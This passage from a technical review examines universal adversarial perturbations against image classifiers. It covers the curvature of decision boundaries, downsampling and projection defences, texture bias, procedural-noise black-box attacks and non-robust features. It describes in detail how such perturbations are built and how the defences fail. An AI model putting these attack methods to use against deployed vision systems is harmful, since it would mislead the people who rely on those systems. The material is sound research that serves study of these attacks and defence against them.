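where $b$ is the slope and $h$ the second derivative. If $b$ is zero and $h$ is positive, $c$ catches up once $|s|$ reaches $\sqrt{2g/h}$. With $g = 4$, that takes a step of 4 when $h = 0.5$ but only 2 when $h = 2$. Adding and subtracting the pattern work equally well, because $s$ is squared. If $h$ is negative, $c$ falls further behind in both directions, and if both $h$ and $b$ are zero, nothing happens. A nonzero slope only moves the centre of the symmetrical curve away from the image, to $s = -b/h$.

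The search runs separately for each class $c$:

1. Take every image that the network doesn't assign to $c$, and note its predicted label $k$.
2. Use DeepFool to move the image to roughly the nearest point on the boundary between $k$ and $c$.
3. Compute the Hessian of $F_c - F_k$ at that point. This is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives $h$ for every direction.
4. Average the Hessians over all images and find the eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues, which give the average curvature along each.

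A direction gets a large eigenvalue only if the boundaries near many images curve the same way along it. The networks' boundaries are actually made of flat pieces, so Jetley and colleagues estimated the curvature from differences between gradients at nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary.

They adapted a method that *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) used to explain why universal perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 100 images to find shared directions along which the decision boundaries curve in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the norm that ordinary random noise needs to fool it on most images. Mixtures of directions perpendicular to the boundaries, which contain no information about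 curvature, fooled it on fewer images.

### What happens to the class scores

Jetley and colleagues then moved whole datasets along the directions they had found. When they moved images either way along the most positively curved direction for a class, the typical score for that class rose until it exceeded every other score. The share of images that the network newly assigned to the class grew steadily with distance. When they moved images along the most negatively curved directions, the network stopped assigning images that belonged to the class to it. Along flat directions, the scores hardly changed over a wide range of distances.

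The search ties each direction to a class, so the match between them is expected. It is more surprising that directions computed from an average over many images work on nearly all of those images, and that they work far outside the small region where a second-order approximation should hold.

The curves for individual images also had nearly the same shape. For the frog score on CIFAR-10, changing the starting image mostly moved the whole curve up or down. Jetley and colleagues express this as a sum of two functions:

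$$F_c(x) \approx G(x \cdot \hat{d}) + H(x_\perp)$$

Here $x_\perp$ is the image with its component along $\hat{d}$ removed. In a linear classifier, $G$ would be a straight line. The curves Jetley and colleagues measured are bent, so the gain from a fixed perturbation depends on how much of the pattern the image already contains, but hardly on anything else in it.

They suggest that the symmetry comes from photographs. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky share a label even though their contrast with the sky is reversed, so a useful detector has to ignore the sign of the contrast. Digits in MNIST always have the same contrast, and networks trained on them don't always respond symmetrically.

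Jetley and colleagues also use this to explain dominant labels. They argue that a perturbation along a direction associated with one class sends most images to that class. This explains why most of the misclassified images get the same label, but it doesn't predict which class will dominate, because every class has such directions.

### Keeping some directions and discarding the rest

If the network relies on the curved directions, it should still classify images that contain nothing else. To test this, Jetley and colleagues took the $d$ most curved directions for each class, combined them into a set of perpendicular directions $Q_d$, and replaced every image with its projection:

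$$x^d = Q_d Q_d^\top x$$

With ten directions for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, for example, the projected images vary in at most 100 of their 3,072 dimensions. Jetley and colleagues plotted accuracy against $d$ for the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved directions, these two sets combined, and the flattest directions.

In many cases, the network needed only a small number of curved directions to make most of the decisions it makes on full images. Directions of positive and negative curvature worked about equally well, although a conference reviewer asked why the curves for positive curvature on CIFAR-100 looked different from the rest. The flattest directions gave much lower accuracy. Accuracy on training and test images was almost identical for the most curved directions and differed only when less curved ones were included. What the network learned about the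 sensitive directions therefore carries over to new images, so these directions are not a product of overfitting.

Jetley and colleagues projected three kinds of adversarial perturbation onto the same sets of directions: DeepFool perturbations, universal perturbations from the original algorithm, and perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The sets that were most useful for classification also contained the largest share of the perturbations' norm.

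They also ran DeepFool using only the directions in a given set. On MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, it needed small perturbations for sets that retained much of the image and large ones for sets that retained little. When a person could recognise the object in an image projected onto a set, a small perturbation within that set was enough to change the network's classification.

That result also suggests a weakness in the comparison with flat directions. If those directions contain little of the image, the network receives an almost blank input, and any classifier would do badly on it. A fairer comparison would use sets of flat and curved directions that retain the same share of the image's norm.

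### Downsampling as a defence

Many proposed defences try to remove the perturbation by discarding part of the image. Jetley and colleagues tested one on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet test images. They shrank each image from 227 pixels on a side and enlarged it again before passing it to the network. The fooling ratios below are for DeepFool perturbations computed on the network without this resizing and then multiplied by 1, 2, 5 or 10.

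| Reduced size | Accuracy, clean images | Fooling ratio, ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

At 200 pixels, the defence cuts the fooling ratio by two thirds and lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. But DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary, so removing even a little of the perturbation can undo its effect. Making the perturbation five times as large restores the fooling ratio to 94%, and its norm is still only about 1% of the image's.

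Stronger compression gives some lasting protection but reduces accuracy more. When images are shrunk to 100 pixels, accuracy falls by almost ten points, and a fivefold perturbation still fools the network on 75% of images. These figures overstate the protection because the attack does not account for the defence. When Jetley and colleagues ran DeepFool using the directions that survive the shrinking, it was as effective as it had been against the undefended network.

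The leftmost fooling ratios rise as the images shrink, although less of the perturbation survives. Shrinking probably changes some labels even without a perturbation, and a column for unperturbed images would show how many. Downsampling is also a rough test of the main claim, because it removes fine detail rather than the directions to which the network is most sensitive. Projecting images onto the flat directions comes closer to removing those sensitive directions, and it did make accuracy collapse.

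### The cost depends on whether the network can retrain

All these experiments changed the images, not the network's weights. They show what a trained network relies on, which may be more than the task requires. One reviewer asked how the argument could be consistent with defences that claimed robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, and another complained that it didn't explain why robustness and accuracy conflict.

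In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) changed the training data instead, and confirmed that the data determine which directions a network is sensitive to. In most networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary is close to an image along low frequencies (broad, smooth variations in brightness) and far away along high ones (fine detail). When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image, the close boundaries largely shifted to the high frequencies. This intervention supports the conclusion of Jetley and colleagues, whose own evidence was correlational.

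CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to perturbations across the whole frequency spectrum, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could test whether the networks need high frequencies by removing them. They kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency components in each image. A DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. The same architecture trained on filtered images lost only about 3% of its accuracy on ordinary test images, and perturbations confined to high frequencies had little effect on it. A few extra epochs of training on filtered images made an existing network similarly insensitive to these perturbations.

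So removing directions that a network uses can greatly reduce its accuracy but have little effect on a network trained without them. The retrained network isn't robust in general, because it still has decision boundaries that an attacker can cross using the low frequencies, as Jetley and colleagues would predict. But the 3% loss is a much better estimate of how much the task depends on the high frequencies than the original network's drop to 27.45%.

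Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which a network can become more vulnerable without becoming more accurate. Either of two features separates the classes perfectly. Along the first, the classes lie at $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so a boundary halfway between them is only $\epsilon$ from every point. Along the second, points of the two classes alternate at intervals of 10, so boundaries can be 5 away from the nearest points. When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, a fully connected network used the alternating feature. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the first feature, where a change of little more than 0.5 can fool it. Its test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

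An alternating boundary would have given the network a margin almost ten times as large, but the network learned a single straight one, apparently because it was easier to learn. Real photographs may not allow such an alternative. Still, the example shows that accurate classifiers need not be vulnerable along the directions they use. It also suggests a possible answer to the reviewer who asked for a cause, which is that training can favour a simple boundary over one farther from the data.

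### Removal experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the idea that attacks concentrate in a few directions, but provides less evidence on whether accuracy depends on them. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, identify sensitive directions from the network's weights and the units that an image activates, without computing input gradients. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

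Johnson and Rim's directions vary from image to image, whereas those of Jetley and colleagues are shared across images. Johnson and Rim removed their directions from the perturbations and left the images unchanged, so the experiment tests whether the network is vulnerable along these directions, but not whether it needs them to classify correctly. They also trained networks to respond less along these directions. For perturbations of up to 2% of the image's norm, these networks were as robust as ones trained on adversarial examples from a three-step attack. For larger perturbations, the networks trained on adversarial examples were more robust.

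An older line of defences projects images onto their leading principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and discards the rest. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reviews evidence that this forces attackers to use larger perturbations, and proposes a version in which each component involves few pixels. These defences rank directions by how much the images vary, regardless of how sensitive the network is to each one, so they can discard directions that strongly affect the network but matter little for the task. The downsampling results raise the question of whether the attacker knew about the projection.

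*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) adds extra dimensions to the input and holds them at fixed values during training. Attacks mostly exploit these dimensions, and resetting them after an attack restores accuracy to about 85%, while accuracy on clean images stays at 95.63%. The reset can't harm clean images because they already have the fixed values. By contrast, the directions that Jetley and colleagues studied contain part of the photograph, so removing them changes clean images too. An attacker who expected the reset would also have no reason to use the extra dimensions.

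*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) also removes projections during training, but from the network's internal features instead of the pixels. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, this moved the classes further apart and widened the margin around the boundary. Like the filtered CIFAR-10 images, this result suggests that a network can adapt to losing some directions if they are removed early enough, though a toy example can't show how much accuracy a large network would keep.

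### Curved directions or independent features?

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues welcomed the finding that universal perturbations act like features of a class but disputed the explanation. According to them, Jetley and colleagues think perturbations do this by exploiting highly curved directions. Zhang and colleagues say their own account, in which the perturbation itself contains the features, doesn't depend on the shape of the decision boundary. They note that they can compute perturbations by ordinary gradient descent, whereas Jetley and colleagues relied on DeepFool, which works with boundaries.

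There is less disagreement about curvature than this suggests. Partway through their paper, Jetley and colleagues switched from Hessians to the singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations, which ranked directions by their usefulness for classification much as curvature had. A dominant label doesn't require curvature either, as the linear classifier showed.

The original universal algorithm contains no term for curvature, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the decision boundaries were strongly curved along its perturbations and nearly flat along random directions. The perturbations of Zhang and colleagues could be examined in the same way. If they also followed curved directions, "contains features" and "exploits curvature" would be two descriptions of the same patterns, one based on the network's response and the other on the geometry behind it.

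The accounts differ over what happens to the photograph. In Jetley and colleagues' formula, the rest of the image still contributes its own part of the score. Zhang and colleagues write that the perturbation corrupts the image's features until the network can't recognise them, citing correlations close to zero between the scores for clean and perturbed images. Simple addition could also produce a low correlation if the perturbation's scores were large enough. For the lorikeet on VGG-19, the correlation was 0.06. Addition alone could explain this if the standard deviation of the photograph's scores were about 6% of the sum's, assuming the photograph's scores are unrelated to the perturbation's. Comparing the two standard deviations would show whether addition is enough or whether the perturbation suppresses the photograph.

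Subtracting a perturbation would be another informative test. The symmetrical curves imply that a large enough step backward along a curved direction leads to the same class as a step forward. But the claim that a pattern contains sea-lion features does not imply that its negative contains them too.

The larger difference concerns ordinary photographs. If Jetley and colleagues are right, the network uses the direction of a "sea lion" perturbation when it classifies real sea lions. Removing a set of such directions from sea-lion photographs should then lower their "sea lion" scores more than removing random directions that account for as much of the image. Zhang and colleagues' account allows either outcome, because a network could respond strongly to a pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs. Jetley and colleagues did find universal perturbations concentrated in the directions useful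 for classification, but they used DeepFool to find both the perturbations and the directions, so some of the overlap may come from the shared method.

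## What do universal perturbations look like, and which parts of them do the work?

Researchers magnify universal perturbations to make their structure visible. Park and colleagues, for example, cut off pixel values more than three standard deviations from zero and stretched the rest over the full range from black to white. Magnified perturbations typically show repeated textures, and many targeted ones contain recognisable pieces of the target class.

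### What people can recognise

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten groups of ImageNet classes, including birds, cats, cars and fungi, and computed targeted perturbations for each group. In the magnified patterns they could make out birds, an insect, mushrooms, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars and trucks. They found similar patterns for a VGG-11 network. They also found some for a network trained on all of ImageNet, but picked the clearest of these by hand, so the pictures don't show how common such patterns are. On CIFAR-10 the optimisation occasionally failed for "bird" and "cat", and the failed patterns showed nothing recognisable.

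An image-dependent perturbation towards "bird" looks like noise to a person, even after magnification. Park and colleagues used the same optimisation method for image-dependent and universal perturbations, so the difference comes from the number of images that a perturbation has to work on. The bird patterns became clearer as they increased this number, and were obvious only from about 64 images upwards. Altered copies of a single photograph also produced similar but fainter patterns. A likely reason is that changes that help with only one image partly cancel out over many images, while changes that help with all of them add up.

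*X-Transfer Attacks* describes untargeted perturbations as generally lacking any meaning people can recognise, but there are exceptions. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) computed an untargeted perturbation for ResNet-50 that clearly looks like coral. The network labelled the pattern by itself "coral", and usually gave the same label to photographs with the pattern added.

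What people recognise in a perturbation doesn't always match the network's label, though. Many of the CLIP perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text, but the CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated things such as cheese. The patterns became clearer to people as the attack became more successful. Perturbations generated with encoders trained on aerial and satellite images resembled those images, so the training data seem to affect a perturbation's appearance even when the attacker chooses no target.

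### Testing patches one at a time

To test whether the network responds to the recognisable parts of a perturbation, such as a bird's head, Park and colleagues cut 64 patches of 80 × 80 pixels from random positions in each perturbation. They added each patch to the test images on its own and measured the targeted success rate. A person could most easily recognise the target class in the patches with the highest rates.

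Park and colleagues tested whether some patches succeed only because they contain larger pixel changes. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the patches differed widely in norm, so the researchers scaled all of them up to the norm of the strongest. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the norms were already similar, and the result was the same. In a separate test on one bird perturbation, they amplified several patches by different factors, and the more recognisable patches remained more effective throughout.

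Park and colleagues judged by eye how recognisable each patch was. The evidence for the link would be stronger if people who didn't know the success rates had ranked the patches.

A patch that achieves little alone may still contribute to the whole perturbation. An $\ell_2$ constraint limits the total change across the image, so the optimisation keeps unhelpful areas faint. An $\ell_\infty$ constraint limits each pixel separately, so the optimisation can fill unhelpful areas without weakening the rest, and the patterns there could be by-products of the optimisation.

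Park and colleagues checked this on their $\ell_\infty$ perturbations by blanking out the low-scoring patches or replacing them with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Both changes lowered the success rate. They conclude that the low-scoring patches interact with the rest of the pattern and make it slightly more effective. A patch's success rate in isolation therefore doesn't measure its full contribution.

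Huang and colleagues obtained the opposite result with their coral perturbation, which looked most like coral in the corners and least in the centre. Pasting a copy of the top left corner over the centre raised the fooling ratio from 80.3% to 81.1%. Covering the centre instead with four copies of a smaller coral-like piece, each one sixteenth of the pattern's area, raised it to 84.3%.

The two experiments differ too much to contradict each other directly. Huang and colleagues edited one untargeted perturbation for a network with 1,000 classes and measured the fooling ratio, whereas Park and colleagues measured the targeted success rate. Pasting in more coral could change the labels of more images without changing more of them to "coral", so it would help to know the edited pattern's targeted success rate.

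Huang and colleagues then built the repetition into the optimisation. They optimised one small tile $u$ and repeated it to fill the image:

$$\max_u \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}\big(x_i + \mathcal{T}(u,\alpha)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathcal{T}(u,\alpha)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack's loss for one image, $\epsilon$ is the norm budget, and $\mathcal{T}$ lays out $\alpha$ copies of the tile in each direction. With $\alpha = 4$ there are 16 copies, so the optimisation involves only a sixteenth as many pixel values. Huang and colleagues report that tiling raised the fooling ratio for several attack methods and networks.

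The improvement is surprising because ordinary optimisation can also produce a tiled pattern, so the best unrestricted pattern must do at least as well on the training images as the best tiled one. Either ordinary optimisation fails to find the best pattern, or its patterns generalise less well to new images. In both cases, a strong universal perturbation evidently doesn't need any structure larger than the tile.

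### Shifting the pattern

Pasting a corner into the centre can work only if the network responds to the pattern in its new position. Park and colleagues tested this by shifting whole perturbations horizontally and vertically in steps of four pixels. Anything shifted off one edge re-entered at the opposite edge, so none of the pattern was lost. They used 256 test images and the target class "bird". They shifted each image-dependent perturbation over its own image. For universal perturbations, they averaged the results over ten perturbations.

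Image-dependent perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations lost some of their effect but stayed above chance after much larger shifts. The results were similar without the wrap-around, and Park and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-10.

They also explain why this should happen. Let $T$ be a shift with wrap-around and $T^{-1}$ the shift back. Adding a shifted perturbation to an image $x$ is the same as shifting the image back, adding the original perturbation, and shifting the sum:

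$$x + T(v) = T\big(T^{-1}(x) + v\big)$$

The image $T^{-1}(x)$ is a photograph with its contents moved, so adding a universal perturbation $v$ towards class $t$ should make the network label it $t$. If the network gives shifted images the same label, it will also label the right-hand side $t$, so the shifted perturbation works on $x$. The first step fails for an image-dependent perturbation, because a pattern made for $x$ is not guaranteed to work on $T^{-1}(x)$.

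Both assumptions hold only roughly. Wrap-around leaves a seam that real photographs don't have, and convolutional networks are somewhat sensitive to shifts, so a shifted perturbation should lose some of its effect. The argument also applies to other transformations. A mirrored photograph still looks plausible, so a mirrored universal perturbation should work too, but an upside-down one may not.

Park and colleagues list tolerance to shifts as one of the properties that make universal perturbations more like the patterns people respond to. But they argue this without mentioning what the pattern looks like. An unrecognisable universal perturbation would tolerate shifts just as well, so the translation test is weak evidence that the network is responding to a bird's head. The patch test is better evidence.

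### Are the patterns really different from one another?

Tolerance to shifts is also relevant to a disagreement about how varied universal perturbations are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that their five perturbations for GoogLeNet have a similar pattern, but concluded that they are diverse because the inner products between them were small (at most 0.1). Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for the same target gave similar-looking patterns, and they doubt that inner products between pixel values are the right measure of diversity.

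A pattern of stripes shows why. Take stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave with a period of $\lambda$ pixels, and shift a copy by $s$ pixels. Over whole periods, the normalised inner product of the two is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi s}{\lambda}\right)$$

When the pattern has a period of 8 pixels, shifting it by 2 pixels gives an inner product of 0 with the original. A person would still call the two patterns the same, and a network that tolerates shifts would respond to them in the same way. Five perturbations with small inner products could therefore be rearrangements of one pattern.

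Park and colleagues tried to get more varied perturbations by adding a penalty that pushed apart the network's internal responses to different perturbations, but the resulting patterns still contained the same elements in different places. They got more variety when they trained a network to distinguish six kinds of bird and targeted each kind separately. One pattern showed the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich. The variety seems to depend on which distinctions the network has learned to make.

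An experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives some support to the opposing view, that universal perturbations are not all essentially one pattern. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network further on images with these perturbations added. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%. If the perturbations were all essentially one pattern, training on ten of them should have protected the network better. But retraining also changes the network, so the new perturbation may exploit a weakness that the original network didn't have.

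The two groups may also be answering different questions. Small inner products show that many separate directions in pixel space can fool a network, which matters for the geometry of its decision boundaries, but those directions could still contain the same features. Zhang and colleagues' five VGG-16 perturbations failed on largely the same images, which suggests that separate runs can produce perturbations with much the same effect.

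### Do these networks rely on texture?

Many researchers attribute the repeated patterns to a preference for texture in networks trained on ImageNet. The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two classes, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers matched the texture 82.8% of the time for VGG-16, 77.9% for ResNet-50, 68.8% for GoogLeNet and 57.1% for AlexNet.

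They also tested networks that can't combine information from regions larger than a set size. A network restricted to regions of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small details evidently carry a lot of information about an ImageNet photograph's class. If a network relies on such details, covering a photograph with the texture of coral might well make the network label it "coral".

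Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the style-transfer images keep pieces of the texture source's outlines and spread its texture over the background as well as the object. Participants in the 2018 study also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, and smoothed surfaces with a filter to reduce texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

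| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The finer shuffling reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the contours of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this dependence.

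The comparison between the columns is not entirely fair. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle removes most of the shape information. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. The low figure for ResNet-50 could partly reflect sensitivity to those edges.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that the suppression tests don't fully account for fine texture, and that many of the style-transfer images are unrecognisable. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the style-transfer images and the texture in 21%. A ratio of shape answers to texture answers hides these failures, because 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues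 made clearer test images, on which convolutional networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. These figures don't measure a preference for shape or texture either, because the shape and texture images come from different classes.

The broad claim that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape is therefore unsettled. The narrower claim that small regions of an image strongly influence them has better support, and it is enough to explain the patch test. But all these studies used shapes and textures at full strength, so they don't explain why a barely visible texture would override a clearly visible object.

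### Textures made without an optimisation

If texture alone can fool a network, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise one. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested this with formulas that computer-graphics artists use to draw natural-looking surfaces. Perlin noise blends random gradients on a grid into a smooth, cloudy field $S(x,y)$. Co and colleagues passed this field through a sine function, which turns it into winding bands:

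$$G(x,y) = \sin\big(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\big)$$

A larger $\phi$ gives thinner bands. They also used Gabor noise, which scatters many copies of a small striped patch over the image. Each kind of noise has only four adjustable parameters, which they chose at random. The budget was 16 brightness levels, more than the usual 10.

The table gives the share of 5,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a convolutional network, labelled incorrectly.

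| | Random noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median pattern | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Strongest pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

These rates include the 22.3% of images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. The median Perlin pattern thus adds about 35 percentage points to the error, while random noise of the same size adds about 5. The strongest Perlin pattern caused errors on 86.7% of images for VGG-19 and 77.4% for ResNet-50. Co and colleagues chose these kinds of noise for their resemblance to known universal perturbations, but the attack used no information from the network it targeted.

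Most of these patterns had no strongly dominant label. The most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of inputs for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and to at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns. One Gabor pattern had an error rate of 58.9%, but only 6.0% of the misclassified images received its top label, "quilt". A single fixed pattern can therefore fool a large share of images without favouring one class, which the figures for the NAG generator had left open.

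There were exceptions. With the strongest Gabor pattern, the network labelled 37.8% of the fooled images "window screen", or about 23% of all images. Perlin patterns often produced the label "brain coral", and "maze" and "shower curtain" were also common. The patterns' winding bands look a little like these things, and "brain coral" was also the dominant label for optimised perturbations on several networks. A resemblance to some class's texture may therefore help to determine which label dominates, but a perturbation can fool the network without such a resemblance.

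Co and colleagues themselves doubt that texture bias is the full explanation, because it doesn't account for the large effects of such small changes to a texture. They suggest that the patterns disturb the simple edge and stripe detectors in a network's early layers, which respond to similar features in photographs of every class. This would explain why the errors spread over many labels. Optimised perturbations with a dominant label must do something more specific, since the errors they cause converge on one class.

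### Networks trained to ignore texture

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture in 81% of cases, up from 22%. If universal perturbations depended on a preference for texture, they should be much less effective on this network.

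Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the prediction in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019). They computed an untargeted perturbation for each of several ResNet-50 networks, with a budget of 10 brightness levels. The fooling ratio exceeded 90% for every network. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the most damaging universal perturbation.

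| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.13% | 7.50% |
| Repainted ImageNet | 60.18% | 7.65% |
| Both | 74.59% | 8.33% |

Training on repainted images gave practically no protection. Targeted perturbations also worked, with a success rate between 50% and 70% for most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and only slightly lower for the network trained on both sets. The perturbations looked different for differently trained networks, even when they had the same target. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that the new training data changed which features the networks are vulnerable to, but didn't make the networks less vulnerable.

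This conclusion is supported by an exception, a network trained on both sets and then again on ordinary ImageNet alone. Its perturbation looked much like that of the network trained only on ordinary images. The additional training on ordinary images apparently brought the old weaknesses back.

The result shows that universal perturbations can exist without texture bias, as the style-transfer test measures it. Local shape could still explain them, because a network that ignores the texture of paintings still has to respond to contours, and a faint pattern can add contours.

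### Texture or object part?

Whether the patterns count as textures depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. A picture of many bottles side by side is a texture by this definition, but a single bottle isn't. A perturbation full of small bird heads could therefore count as a texture, even though each head is part of an object.

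Kim and colleagues define texture more strictly, as something that must remain recognisable when cut into patches of various sizes, as a honeycomb does. They count non-repeating structures, including small distinctive parts, as shape. Park and colleagues' bird perturbations don't meet this definition of texture, because patches from the same perturbation differ greatly in how recognisable and effective they are. Huang and colleagues' coral perturbation comes closer, and Kim and colleagues list brain coral among the classes that people identify mainly by texture.

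Targeted perturbations towards birds, dogs or cats are therefore better described as "scattered object parts", and those towards coral and similar classes as "texture". The large-scale arrangement of the pattern seems to matter little in either case, because shifted and tiled patterns still work. The outlines of cars and trucks might be an exception, if the network responds only to the whole outline.

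One could find out by applying the shuffling method of Burgert and colleagues to the perturbation instead of the photograph. This would mean cutting the perturbation into smaller and smaller pieces, rearranging them, and adding the result to intact photographs. A coral texture should keep working until the pieces are very small. A bird perturbation should fail once the cuts go through the birds' heads, and a car perturbation should fail while the pieces are still much larger if it depends on the car's outline.

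## Do universal perturbations carry non-robust features that generalise?

People can make out birds' heads in some universal perturbations, but these patterns may not help people or networks identify real birds. Ilyas and colleagues devised a way to test this for image-dependent perturbations in 2019, and Park and colleagues repeated the test with universal ones in 2021.

### Training a network on wrong labels

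The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image $x$, pick a target class $t$ at random, whatever the image shows.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', t)$$

4. Throw away the correct label and store the perturbed image with the label $t$.
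5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A photograph of a dog may have the label "truck", and because the targets are random, dogs appear under every label about equally often. The object a person sees in an image therefore doesn't help predict its label, so the new network has to rely on the perturbations.

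Suppose the experimenters had instead stamped a faint barcode on each training image, with a different barcode for each label. The new network could fit the training set perfectly by reading the barcodes. But the test images have no barcodes, so with ten classes it would get about 10% of them right, which is chance. If a network trained on perturbations does better than chance, the perturbations must contain real predictive signal, meaning that perturbations towards "truck" share some property with ordinary photographs of trucks.

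The networks did much better than chance. On CIFAR-10 the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

### Leaked robust features

The signal doesn't have to be non-robust, however. In a reply to Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, Ilyas and colleagues give an example of how a robust feature can leak into the perturbations. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. It is plainly robust, because no perturbation can reverse its sign. With random labels, half the cats have the label "cat" and a value of 1.1, while the other half have the label "dog" and a value of 0.9. Counting "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1, and treating the dogs in the same way, the average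 product of feature and label is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.9) = 0.1$$

The perturbations create a weak correlation that would be 0 without them. The new network could use this correlation to learn the difference between cats and dogs from a robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues had anticipated this with a second version of the dataset, in which the target depends on the original class. For example, every image could take the label of the next class. In the cat and dog example, all cats would have the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, so the average product would be −0.9 and a network that relied on the robust feature would get the test images wrong. Accuracy in this version fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, which is still high given that the robust features in the training set were all associated with the wrong class.

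Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 by taking ten features from a linear classifier trained to be robust, one weighted sum of pixels per class, and training a new linear classifier on those features alone. The new classifier reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-target images and 6.81% after training on the version with systematically wrong labels. The first result shows some leakage, and Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because more complicated robust features might add to it. Goh compares the figure with a total of 88%, which seems to be the result for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share than that comparison suggests. Goh found no leakage with the systematically wrong labels, so the 43.7% accuracy from that version is the better evidence for non-robust features.

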